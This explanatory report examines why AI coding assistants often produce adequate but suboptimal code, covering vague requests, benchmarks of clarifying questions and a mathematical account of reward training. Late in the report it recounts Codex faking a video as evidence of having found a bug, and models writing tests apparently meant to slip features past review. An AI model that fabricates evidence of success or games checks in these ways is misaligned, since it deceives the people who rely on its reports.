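# Do AI coding assistants write good-enough code, and what does that mean for software quality and programmers' expertise?

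## What is meant by good-enough software?

AI coding assistants are programs, built on large language models, that write code in response to requests in ordinary language. Some suggest a few lines for a programmer to copy. Others, known as coding agents, edit a project's files, run the code and submit the change on their own. The code often does what the user asked but is longer or clumsier than an expert's. "Good-enough software" is a term from the 1990s for software that people release although they know it could be better. As assistants have spread, people have again begun to argue about when releasing such software is acceptable, and to ask what happens to programmers who accept good-enough code all day.

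### The toHeaderValue case

In Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs and almost good code*, a programmer describes a routine change that mostly mirrored what the software already did. The programmer gave the job to a frontier model (one of the most capable then available) and got back a little over 200 lines of code. Twenty-four of them formed a function, a named piece of code that does one job, called toHeaderValue. It makes any text a user has typed safe to put in an HTTP header, the labelled information that travels with each message between a browser and a website. Otherwise, an attacker could insert headers of their own.

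The function deletes unprintable characters, replaces slashes with underscores and then encodes every remaining character except letters, digits and a dozen permitted symbols. Each encoded character becomes one or more codes, each made of a percent sign and two hexadecimal (base-16) digits. Numbers below 16 need only one hexadecimal digit, so a helper function, padHex, adds a leading zero.

The programmer confirmed that the idea was sound and that the tests covered the unusual inputs. Tests are short programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The tests passed, and although the code was not pretty, the programmer accepted it because it was self-contained and could be replaced later without changing the rest. Then the project failed an automatic check of statement coverage, which requires tests to run every statement. No test could run the part of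 padHex that adds the zero, because the program had already deleted unprintable characters, including all those with codes below 32. padHex therefore never received a number small enough to need padding.

Removing the padding would have made the encoder depend silently on a filter elsewhere in the function, while keeping it would have left in a branch that never runs. The programmer instead wrote a new version that passes the text to an existing routine for encoding web addresses. The new version was nine lines long, 15 fewer than the model's, which shortened the whole change by about 8%. The model's version was more exact in one respect, because the relevant standard allows some symbols to stay unencoded and the existing routine encodes them anyway.

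Both versions are functionally correct, meaning they do what they should, as far as tests can show. The model's version is also adequate, which here means it met the stated need and passed its tests, although a clearly better solution was available with reasonable effort. "Best" is harder to define, because most programmers would probably choose the nine-line version, but someone who had to follow the standard exactly might not.

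The case also shows that adequate code is easy to miss, because tests of behaviour don't detect surplus lines that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Even the coverage check caught them by luck. If the surplus lines had been reachable and tested, all 24 lines would have been released. From this experience, Entropic Thoughts puts the surplus at perhaps 10% when top models do easy tasks, but this is a guess based on one function and an unnamed model.

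### Satisficing

Economists and psychologists use the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets a standard instead of searching for the best one. Herbert Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, explains it using the example of a business firm. The textbook firm can find its most profitable output with calculus, but a real firm has to guess at demand, invent products and schedule a factory, and nobody can compute the best answer to all of that. Its managers therefore accept good-enough alternatives, in Simon's words, "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice".

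A person has an aspiration level, an expectation of what is attainable, for each dimension that matters. An alternative satisfices if it meets all of these expectations. If none does, the person looks for new alternatives and gradually lowers the expectations until one qualifies. The programmer in the toHeaderValue case behaved much like this. The code worked, its tests were thorough and its flaws were contained, so the programmer stopped searching. The coverage check in effect added a dimension on which the code fell short, and the programmer started searching again.

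This case differs from Simon's account, in which the satisficer settles because the optimum is out of reach. Someone who knew the library could have written the nine-line version in minutes. Simon also records a disagreement relevant to the rest of this report. Milton Friedman and other economists held that the gap between satisfactory and best matters little, while Simon thought it mattered a great deal. The word "satisficing" applies only loosely to the model. Simon wrote that the AI methods of his day, which searched selectively by rules of thumb, generally found satisfactory rather than optimal solutions. But a language model is a different kind of program, and output that looks like satisficing does not establish that anything inside it compares options with a threshold.

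### The argument before language models

Software developers were arguing about "good enough" well before AI coding assistants. Yourdon (1995), in *When good enough software is best*, began with the saying that customers can pick only two of fast, cheap and right. Customers want all three, Yourdon wrote, and developers fail to balance cost, schedule, staffing, functionality and quality rationally. The tester James Bach also argued for good-enough software, and refined his earlier statement of the idea in *Good Enough Quality* (Bach, 1997). An opponent writing for InformIT summarised Bach's position as permission to ship with bugs so long as they are the "right" bugs and the benefits are large enough. That writer wanted developers to fight the idea that bugs are inevitable and to ridicule the economics behind it.

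Gabriel's *The Rise of Worse is Better* (1991) describes a similar dispute about design between two schools. The MIT school wanted "the right thing", meaning a simple interface, complete correctness, consistency, and coverage of every case one could reasonably expect. The New Jersey school, which produced the Unix operating system and the C language, put a simple implementation first and would give up completeness, some consistency and even a little correctness to keep it. Gabriel's example is an interruption that arrives while the operating system is busy with a long task for a program. An MIT designer would have the system back out and resume the task cleanly. Unix returned an error code and left the program to try again, which made Unix easier to build but gave more work to everyone who wrote programs for it.

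Gabriel thought the New Jersey style won because simple systems were easy to move to the cheap machines most people had. They spread while offering 50% to 80% of what users wanted, and improved later, after users had learned to expect less. He thought this worked only if the first version was basically good. He never quite made up his mind, though. Under the pen name Bourbaki, he wrote *Worse is Better is Worse*, which calls publishing the original paper dangerously wrong.

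Neither debate quite fits toHeaderValue. Gabriel's New Jersey programmers sacrificed exactness to keep their code simple, while the model's function was more exact and less simple, so "worse is better" is a poor defence of long-winded code. Bach's opponent worried about bugs that customers run into, but no user of the finished software could have noticed the 15 extra lines.

### Internal quality and technical debt

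In *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* (2019), the software developer and author Martin Fowler distinguishes external from internal quality. External quality is what users can perceive, such as a clear screen layout or the absence of defects. Internal quality is how easy the code is to read, change and extend. Fowler imagines two applications that predict flight delays. They look and behave alike, but one has tidy code and costs $10, while the other has tangled code and costs $6. A customer has no reason to pay the extra $4 today. Some months later, the tidy application is gaining features every week, while the owner of the other is still working through the tangled code to add one. Fowler says skilled developers report that poor code slows them down within weeks, though he concedes that nobody can measure a software team's output well enough to prove it.

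A second case shows that code can work and still damage internal quality. In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) asked agents to extend CCMenu, a small Mac application that shows programmers the status of their automated builds. The new feature had to request data from GitLab, a code-hosting service, with or without a token (a kind of password). The existing code marked tokens as optional, which in the Swift language requires programmers to handle a missing token safely. An agent running Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the token compulsory in its new functions. When that caused an error elsewhere, the agent responded by supplying an empty piece of text whenever there was no token.

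The program ran, but one part of the code used an empty string to mean "no token", while the rest had a proper way to express this, and every place that used the new functions needed the workaround. The right fix was to add a single question mark to a function's declaration. Doernenburg offers this as an anecdote, not a study. He found the later Sonnet 4.5 better, though "by no means high quality", and both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

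Programmers use the term technical debt for the extra work that such shortcuts cause later. The metaphor comes from Cunningham (1992), *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on building software for investment managers. Cunningham wrote that immature code may work and satisfy the customer completely, but that "shipping first time code is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, all the time the team spends working around not-quite-right code is interest, and enough of it can bring an organisation to a standstill. *Managing Technical Debt* applies the term to many kinds of shortcuts, and adds that not all the reasons for taking them are bad.

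### How a change gets into a project

Most serious software projects require code to be reviewed before it is adopted. A contributor submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that shows the lines added and removed. Another person reviews it, comments, and may ask for revisions. Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the project. Google describes three approvals in its published account of code review: one from a colleague who confirms that the code does what it claims and is understandable, one from an owner of that part of the codebase, and one from someone qualified to judge its style in that programming language. One person can often give all three.

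In code review, Google gives more weight to whether other engineers will understand a change as the years pass and the codebase grows than to catching errors. But it also tells reviewers to approve a change that improves the codebase, even if it isn't perfect. Review therefore already included a good-enough standard when people wrote the code.

In open-source projects, anyone may read the code and propose changes, but maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide what to merge. The course notes in MIT's *Beyond the Code* warn students that a maintainer who accepts a proposed change is responsible for it long after the contributor has left. Someone who submits AI-written code is therefore asking the maintainer to take on that responsibility for code that even the contributor may be unable to explain.

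### How assistants work now

Developers make a coding assistant in two broad stages. They first train a language model to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, including public code, so the model learns from clumsy programs as well as elegant ones. They then train it by reward. The model attempts many tasks, tests or human judges score the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score counts only passed tests, 15 surplus lines don't lower it.

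Early assistants produced snippets that a programmer pasted into a file. An agent now reads the project, edits it, runs the tests, revises the code to fix any errors and repeats, sometimes for hours and sometimes with other agents working under it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code, and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, reported in 2026 that most changes to his projects arrive as pull requests opened by agents. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026.

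The same document defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Many, though not all, of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. Their employer sells Claude, but they work with the code every day. Whether code counts as good also depends on the definition. Willison (2026) adds that it should be simple and do no more than the job needs. The original toHeaderValue could plausibly meet Anthropic's definition but would fail Willison's.

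### Three claims

In *Notes from the AI Coding Transition* on emschwartz.me, a software engineer says the period since the start of 2026 has brought a mix of feelings, including "atrophying skills, and understanding less while shipping more". Complaints like this tend to combine three claims, namely that models return adequate code when better code was possible, that reviewers accept it, and that this later harms both the software and people's skills.

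Any of these can be true without the others. Doernenburg's agent produced adequate code, but Doernenburg noticed and had it changed, so a model's habits need not affect the finished program. Review can also be lax when no model is involved. Fowler observes that even the best human teams produce code they would later write differently, and a hurried reviewer can approve that code just as easily.

Adequate code that passes review may also never cause much trouble. A flaw inside one small function does little harm if nobody has to change the function again, and future models may fix the flaws that current ones leave. Entropic Thoughts raises this last possibility but is not convinced by it. What counts as good enough will differ between a throwaway script and a banking system that has to last twenty years.

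Programmers' skill is separate from code quality, because it depends on what they do and only indirectly on the code the assistant returns. Someone whose assistant writes flawless code gets no more practice at writing code than someone whose assistant writes sloppy code, and may get less, because there is nothing to fix.

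## What do models do when a request is vague?

A request can be vague about behaviour or about quality. "Return the largest value in this list" is vague about behaviour if the list mixes numbers and words, because two programs could give different answers and both arguably follow the instruction. A request is vague about quality when it specifies what the program should do but not how fast, simple, secure or easy to extend it should be. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) gives the example "implement a login API", which doesn't mention protecting the passwords.

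Most real requests are vague in both ways. If someone has written tests for the behaviour they want, those tests can expose a wrong guess about it, but they rarely reveal anything about quality, as the surplus lines in toHeaderValue showed.

### Semantic collapse

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that when a task is vague about behaviour, a model given it repeatedly will often return programs that all behave the same way. Researchers have often assumed that the programs would behave differently, and that this disagreement would warn the user that the task was vague.

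They start from a task description d and the set of admissible programs I(d) = {P₁, P₂, …}, meaning every program that fits the description. The user wants one of these, P\*. To find out which readings a model produces, they sample several programs from it, run them on the same test inputs, and group programs whose outputs match on every input. Each group counts as one reading of the task. A nine-line function and a 24-line function belong together if they return the same results, so the method measures behaviour but not code quality.

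Semantic collapse means that all the sampled programs behave the same way, although the description allowed other readings. The collapse is benign if that behavior is what the user wanted and detrimental if it isn't. The user can't tell which has happened, because the programs match in both cases.

One of their examples is MBPP/294, a beginner-level Python exercise that asks for the maximum value in a heterogeneous list (one that mixes whole numbers, fractional numbers and text). Suppose the list contains 3, 7.5 and "cat". Claude Sonnet 4.5 assumed on every trial that the function should return the largest number, which here is 7.5, but the exercise's tests expect the largest whole number, 3. Many readers would agree with the model, since the "intended" answer is only the one the tests happen to check for. So a detrimental collapse can be a sensible guess, even though it gives the wrong result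 to a user who wanted the whole number.

The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, usually with ten samples per task. The tasks came from three benchmarks: 378 problems from MBPP, 164 short problems from HumanEval, and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The models also attempted versions of these problems that researchers had deliberately made vague. MBPP had three such versions, with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions.

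Even on the original descriptions, which researchers generally treat as clear, detrimental collapse affected just over 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. On the vague versions of MBPP, it affected 23% to 55% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness. Vague descriptions made Claude Sonnet 4.5's samples disagree about 2.8 times as much, so the old assumption holds on average, but it is unreliable for any single task.

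On LiveCodeBench, making the descriptions vague left the rate of detrimental collapse about the same or slightly lower. Models often fail these hard problems even with a full description, so the high rate probably reflects consistent failure on difficult tasks more than misreading. MBPP is better evidence about vagueness, although the vagueness is artificial and all three models date from 2025.

### The sampling bound

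How many matching programs would someone need to see before ruling out another reading? Suppose that each new sample has a probability greater than ε of showing a different reading. The chance that one sample fails to show it is then less than 1 − ε, and the chance that k independent samples all fail to show it is less than (1 − ε)ᵏ. If δ is the risk of error that the user will accept, k has to be large enough that (1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and rounding up gives

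k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉.

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is −2.996 divided by −0.105, or 28.4, which rounds up to 29. After 29 matching samples, the user can be 95% confident that another reading has at most a 10% chance of appearing in the next sample. With ten matching samples, the number in the main experiment, that chance could be as high as about 26%. Lowering ε to 1% takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for a single sample of each.

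Extra samples help if the model sometimes interprets the request correctly. On the original MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of detrimental collapse fell from 19.6% with five samples to 8.5% with 25. But the bound describes only what the model is likely to produce and doesn't include P\*, the program the user wants. If a model always takes "maximum value" to mean "largest number", a thousand samples will all share that reading, and a user who wanted an integer will still get the wrong program.

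### When vaguer wording helps

Vague wording doesn't always do harm. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, gave ten models altered versions of the HumanEval problems and of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Some versions replaced exact words with broader ones, such as "sort" with "arrange", and others deleted a single constraint. Deleting a constraint reduced the share of problems the models solved by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. HumanEval descriptions are usually a line or two long, whereas LiveCodeBench problems repeat much of their content in prose, constraints, format rules and worked examples, so a model can often recover what the edit removed.

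Broader wording changed the average score on LiveCodeBench only slightly, because a typical model solved about 41 problems it had previously failed and failed about 43 it had previously solved. In one problem, the program must find the length of the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The correct program doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path through the network. Given the full description, one model wrote a program that subtracted the longest single road instead and returned 14 when the answer was 11. After the researchers deleted the line that limited road lengths to a billion, the model wrote the correct program. The researchers think that line, together with a warning about numbers too large for the computer to store, had steered the model towards a memorised shortcut.

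That is plausible for this problem, but we would also expect nearly equal gains and losses if any rewording randomly changed the results on problems that a model can only just solve. The researchers did find 33 problems on which broader wording helped at least two models and hurt none, but they picked these because the results had improved. The road example also isn't vague in the way that MBPP/294 is, because removing the limit on road lengths from the description doesn't change which trip is shortest. The example suggests that some details in a description are distracting, not that users can safely leave the program's behaviour unspecified.

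### Clarifying questions

Models released in 2025 seldom asked clarifying questions when a request was vague. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted information from 419 competition problems so that each needed one to three clarifying questions, or 1.65 on average. At each turn, a model could ask one question or submit its code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, and GPT-5 asked 0.70. With extended reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved slightly more of the complete problems but asked slightly fewer questions.

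Agents did no better at first. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Many of these gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could ask a simulated colleague for help, but the colleague answered only questions about the gaps. Four leading models solved between 67% and 85% of the software tasks at least once in three tries when they had all the information from the start, but between 1% and 9% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

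Instructions made some difference. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that programmers use at work. With strongly worded guidance about asking questions and an extra tool for doing it, OpenAI's Codex solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%, but Anthropic's Claude Code only improved from 3% to 15%. In the earlier study, the researchers also trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions, and it got better at asking in both domains even when it had trained on only one.

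Newer models have since scored higher. In the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores about 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77% across the software and database tasks combined. GPT-5.4, which was in the original study, scores about 10%. The test's instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. The scores therefore show how well agents ask when instructed to, and a user who types one hurried line may not include that instruction.

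Coding agents complete projects much more often when they can ask about the requirements first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. When agents were allowed to ask, they questioned a simulated client and then had to build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects when it couldn't ask, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking.

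An agent also has to know when to ask a question, and semantic collapse makes this harder. ClarifyGPT, a method from 2024, samples several programs and asks a question only if they behave differently. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1-mini on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, using a second model that knew the intended program to play the user. The questions raised the pass rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well short of the 75.8% the model reached on the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, the first samples all gave the same wrong answer, so the method returned it without asking a question. Some of the questions it did ask didn't help, because when two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an unusual input, the method asks about that input and not about the mistake they share.

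The same method also produces many unnecessary questions, according to *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a way to filter them out. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks with missing details, concludes that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats the user's attention as a scarce resource that several agents compete for. In its mathematical model, an agent with no other work left decides whether to search again or ask based on how many of its searches have failed. So guessing isn't necessarily a mistake, especially if the user would quickly notice a wrong guess and could easily correct it.

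### Unstated quality requirements

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 divides software quality into nine characteristics. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) uses four of them to judge generated code: correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security. A typical request covers only correctness and leaves the model to fill in the other three.

Models can meet many requirements that a prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), then left some of them out of the prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements (70.7%) and worst on requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. When a newer version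 replaced a model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew. None of these jobs involved writing code, and the models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and several versions of Llama 3, are old, so the percentages may not carry over to current coding assistants.

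The most direct evidence for code is about security. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave models 119 small tasks that involve a security risk but never mention security, then ran each program on ordinary inputs and on an attack. Across 32 models and 380,800 programs, the newest models in every family wrote programs that worked and withstood the attack more often than the oldest did. But every family still produced programs that worked on ordinary inputs and were vulnerable to the attack. One of the most persistent weaknesses was HTTP response splitting, in which an attacker inserts line breaks into a header. toHeaderValue guards against this kind of attack, so the model in that case wrote safer but more complicated code than many others do.

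*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29.2% of the working programs written by four open-weight models failed the security test. Lack of knowledge can't explain all such failures. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes models that wrote insecure code and added a comment saying so, in one case "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" Models can also find weaknesses in their own code when asked.

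The evidence on other qualities is more mixed. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*. Many studies found that working generated code ran about as fast as code written by people, but models generally didn't write energy-saving code unless energy use was an explicit goal. Comparisons of maintainability had conflicting results, depending on the task, the prompt and how researchers measured it. About a third of the research concerned security and only 17% maintainability. Yet maintainability and readability were the main concerns of people from seven organisations who attended the team's workshops. Researchers may have studied security more because existing tools can measure it.

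### Wrong guesses and poor solutions

Guessing wrongly what the user wants is a different fault from understanding a task and solving it poorly. A function that returns 7.5 when the user wanted 3 may be short, fast and tidy, but it fails its tests, so it isn't adequate in this report's sense. The original toHeaderValue, by contrast, worked but was longer than necessary. Detrimental collapse therefore isn't evidence that models settle for adequate solutions.

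Li and colleagues partly separated failures to understand a requirement from failures to implement it. After each conversation with the client, one copy of the agent answered questions about the requirements while another copy wrote the software. Depending on the model, the software passed the tests for a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the answer about it was correct, and 34% to 68% of the time when the answer was wrong. Misunderstanding therefore accounts for some failures but not all. For 6% to 8% of the requirements, the agent gave a correct explanation but the software still failed the tests.

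The security results come closest to "adequate, not best", because the programs do what the request says and a safer version often takes only a little more work. But even "adequate" is generous, since most people who ask for a login system would say that protecting the passwords was part of the request, even if they never wrote it down. Simplicity and speed are less clearly part of a request, because a user who mentions neither may not care, and the fastest program is often not the simplest.

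Vagueness about behaviour can also lead to a worse solution. In one of Fang and colleagues' problems, a man crosses a town laid out as a grid and can kick down walls. Given the full description, a model wrote an efficient search over a fixed map. When the researchers deleted the sentence explaining what happens if a kick reaches past the edge of town, the same model wrote a program that copied the whole map after each kick and ran out of time. They suggest that the missing rule made the model fall back on a cautious, literal simulation. This is a single case, and the slow program failed its tests. To show that vague requests produce adequate code, an experiment would have to give models clear and vague versions of the same tasks and compare the quality of only the working programs.

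## Why would a model settle for adequate code?

People usually explain adequate code in one of three ways: models imitate ordinary public code, the people who rate answers during training prefer familiar-looking ones, or training rewards code only for passing tests. All three could be true, and the mathematics of reward training suggests how they might reinforce one another.

### Imitation of public code

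A model trained to predict public code will tend to write code like most of what is public. According to the newsletter essay *AI Is a Mirror of Our Engineering Culture*, the code-hosting site GitHub holds over 518 million projects, most of them personal, inactive or abandoned, while the best commercial code is behind company firewalls. Excellent public projects, such as Linux and the PostgreSQL database, are a tiny share of the total. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph likewise argues that even very sophisticated models make very common mistakes because those mistakes appear often in the training data.

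The count of projects probably exaggerates the problem. Companies filter their training data, and one large, well-maintained project can contain more code than thousands of abandoned ones. A model's output also depends on the context of the request, so it is more likely to write careful code when the file it is editing is carefully written.

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, goes further, arguing that a model's output clusters closer to the mean than its training data does because rare and unusual examples drop out. On this view, a model with unlimited data and computing power would become perfectly average rather than perfectly clever, an end state Gorman calls "super-mediocrity".

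The claim about unlimited data doesn't follow from how prediction training works. That training scores a model on the probability it gave to the text that came next, and a model gets the best possible score when its probabilities match the real frequencies. If 2% of programmers solve a certain problem elegantly, a perfect predictor will do so 2% of the time, so unusual solutions would remain rare with unlimited data but wouldn't disappear.

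Gorman's observation about clustering is easier to defend, both because real models have few examples of rare patterns to learn from and because of how people run them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours the most likely continuation. At temperature T, the program running the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, so a 20% chance falls to about 6%. Temperature acts on small pieces of text rather than whole programs, so its effect on code quality is less direct than these figures suggest, but a value below 1 does push output towards the typical.

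Typical code isn't always clumsy, however. Imitation explains toHeaderValue poorly, since a model that copied common practice should have written something like the nine-line version. It also doesn't easily explain why, in the security tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the newest models in every family wrote safe, working programs more often than the oldest. Public code may have become somewhat safer over those years, but the companies also changed how they trained the models.

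### Reward for passing tests

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it by reward. In an idealised version, the training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a request x, let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model answers with program y, let π(y|x) be the same probability after training, and let r(x,y) be the reward for that program. The quantity to maximise is

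J(π) = Σ π(y|x)·r(x,y) − β·Σ π(y|x)·log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where both sums run over all possible programs. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The number β sets the price of drifting.

The best π can be found without calculus. Define a new set of probabilities,

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

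where Z(x) is whatever number makes them add up to one. Substituting this into the first equation and collecting terms gives

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π\*).

Training can't change the first term, because Z depends only on the starting model, the reward and β. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π\*, so J is largest there. The ideal result of training is therefore the starting model with each program's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

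For any two programs a and b, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

π\*(a|x) / π\*(b|x) = [π₀(a|x) / π₀(b|x)] · exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b)) / β).

If the reward depends only on whether a program passes its tests, two passing programs get equal rewards. The exponential then equals one, so training doesn't change the odds of the model writing one rather than the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before training, 60% of a model's programs for some request fail, 32% pass but are clumsy, and 8% pass and are clean. A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and β is 0.05. Training multiplies the weight of every passing program by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so almost no failures remain. The ratio of clumsy to clean programs stays at 4 to 1, so the trained model returns about 80% clumsy programs and 20% clean ones.

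Clean code is two and a half times as common after training, so the reward hasn't taught the model to write badly. But users mostly saw broken programs before training, and now they mostly see working programs that could be better. People may complain about merely adequate code partly because models now produce fewer broken programs.

Imitation also affects what the model learns from rewards, because the starting model's habits influence which kinds of programs that pass the tests are most common. If the model learned to prefer clumsy code by imitating public code, it keeps that preference because the reward doesn't penalize it.

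A small reward for quality would greatly increase the share of clean programs. If clean passing programs earn an extra 0.1, their odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and they make up about 65% of the answers. The effect depends heavily on β. At β = 0.2, where the penalty for drifting is four times as large, they make up only about 29% with the same bonus.

Developers can also add a check that rejects clumsy code. If the training reward had included the coverage check from the toHeaderValue case, the 24-line version would have scored 0 and the nine-line version 1. Training on problems with time limits, like the one the slow grid-town program failed, similarly gives a model some reward for efficiency. This may help explain why the studies Sun and colleagues reviewed gave more favourable results for speed than for maintainability.

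### How real training differs

Real training doesn't reach the ideal result, and some of the differences make clean code rarer. One is that developers sometimes use little or no penalty for drift. The simplest method, called policy gradient, gives every possible answer a score θ, turns the scores into probabilities, and then adjusts each score by an amount proportional to

π(y|x)·(r(x,y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the model's current average reward. Two passing programs have the same r − r̄, but the one the model already writes more often has a larger π, so its score rises faster and its lead grows. In the invented example, by the time failures have fallen to 1% of answers, about 96% are clumsy and fewer than 3% are clean. That is less clean code than the model wrote before training. The calculation assumes three separate answers and very small adjustments, whereas a real model's answers share billions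 of adjustable numbers, so it shows only a direction in which training can push. The same push towards the commonest answer could contribute to semantic collapse.

Training also spreads habits across tasks. A model that is rewarded for a program with an extra check becomes more likely to add extra checks to other programs. Suppose that programs full of precautions pass 99% of the time and clean ones 95%, because hidden tests occasionally include an odd input. If we treat each habit as a single answer that earns its average reward, the difference of 0.04 at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the cautious style by about 2.2, and the share of clean code falls from 20% to 10%. Here the reward does favour long-winded code, because the precautions sometimes prevent a failure and the extra lines don't lower the reward.

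Training can also reward only the solutions the model happens to write. If one passing program in 500 uses the best solution, a bonus that multiplies its odds by 7.4 raises its share from 0.2% to about 1.5%. In practice, training may end before the model has written the best solution often enough to learn from it.

Finally, a program can pass a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named one and supplied a convincing video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. When Luu tried the same thing by hand, it turned out that Codex had recorded the video in an artificial browser set up to fake the bug. The model was probably GPT-5.0 or 5.1, and one incident can't establish what in its training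 led to this. But training that scores a model on evidence of success would reward such a video unless someone checked how the model had made it.

Luu also reports that models write poor tests. Everyone Luu has talked to who cares about quality considers the tests models write by default somewhere between worthless and marginally useful, while people who previously did almost no testing are delighted with them. As of June 2026, Luu found much the same with fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of random inputs. A fuzzer written by a model often finds serious bugs within minutes but misses basic cases that a person writing one in a hurry would cover.

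When Luu asked around for an explanation, people said that models become good at whatever their developers have built training environments for, meaning sets of tasks with automatic scoring. This explanation is second-hand, but it fits the arithmetic above. If a model is rewarded for passing somebody else's tests, the thoroughness of its own tests affects its score only when they help it find its own errors.

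### Preference for familiar answers

Developers also train models on the judgements of people who compare answers. If raters slightly prefer code that looks familiar, the model will come to write more of it. The same formula gives a sense of how much. Suppose that a rater adds a bonus of α·log π₀(y|x), which is larger for programs the starting model was already likely to write. The ideal result then becomes

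π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

If α equals β, training squares the original odds. If we treat "clumsy" and "clean" as single programs, odds of 4 to 1 for the clumsy one become 16 to 1, and clean code falls from 20% of the passing answers to about 6%. When α and β are both 0.05, the rater's preference for the familiar program is worth only 0.07 on a scale where passing the tests is worth 1, so a bias too small for a rater to notice could have a large effect.

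A preference for familiar code could equally favour good code. An experienced programmer is more familiar with a call to a standard routine than with a hand-written encoder, and would probably have preferred the nine-line toHeaderValue. Familiarity does harm only when the familiar solution is worse, or when raters are too hurried or inexperienced to tell which is better.

There is little evidence that human approval has shaped coding models in this way. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, says that models seem to aim for tests "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Chu is describing tests that look diligent but don't try to break the code the way a good tester would. Training on the opinions of people who skim could produce such tests, but so could imitation, since much public code has tests of this kind.

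### Goals with a score

If pass-or-fail rewards are to blame, models should do better than adequate when the goal has a score that can keep improving. An agent told to make a program faster can measure whether each change helped and has no obvious place to stop, whereas one told to make the tests pass can stop once they do.

Scoring a model's programs and keeping the best one can improve the result without changing the model. If the trained model writes clean code 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten working programs is clean is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and someone who can recognise the cleanest can then choose it. If training has reduced clean code to under 3% of answers, the chance falls to about 24%. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a more elaborate form of this search, in which a language model proposes changes to a program, the system scores each version automatically,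 and later attempts build on the best ones. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions AlphaEvolve among several reported contributions to hard optimisation problems, but warns that people are more likely to report successes than failures.

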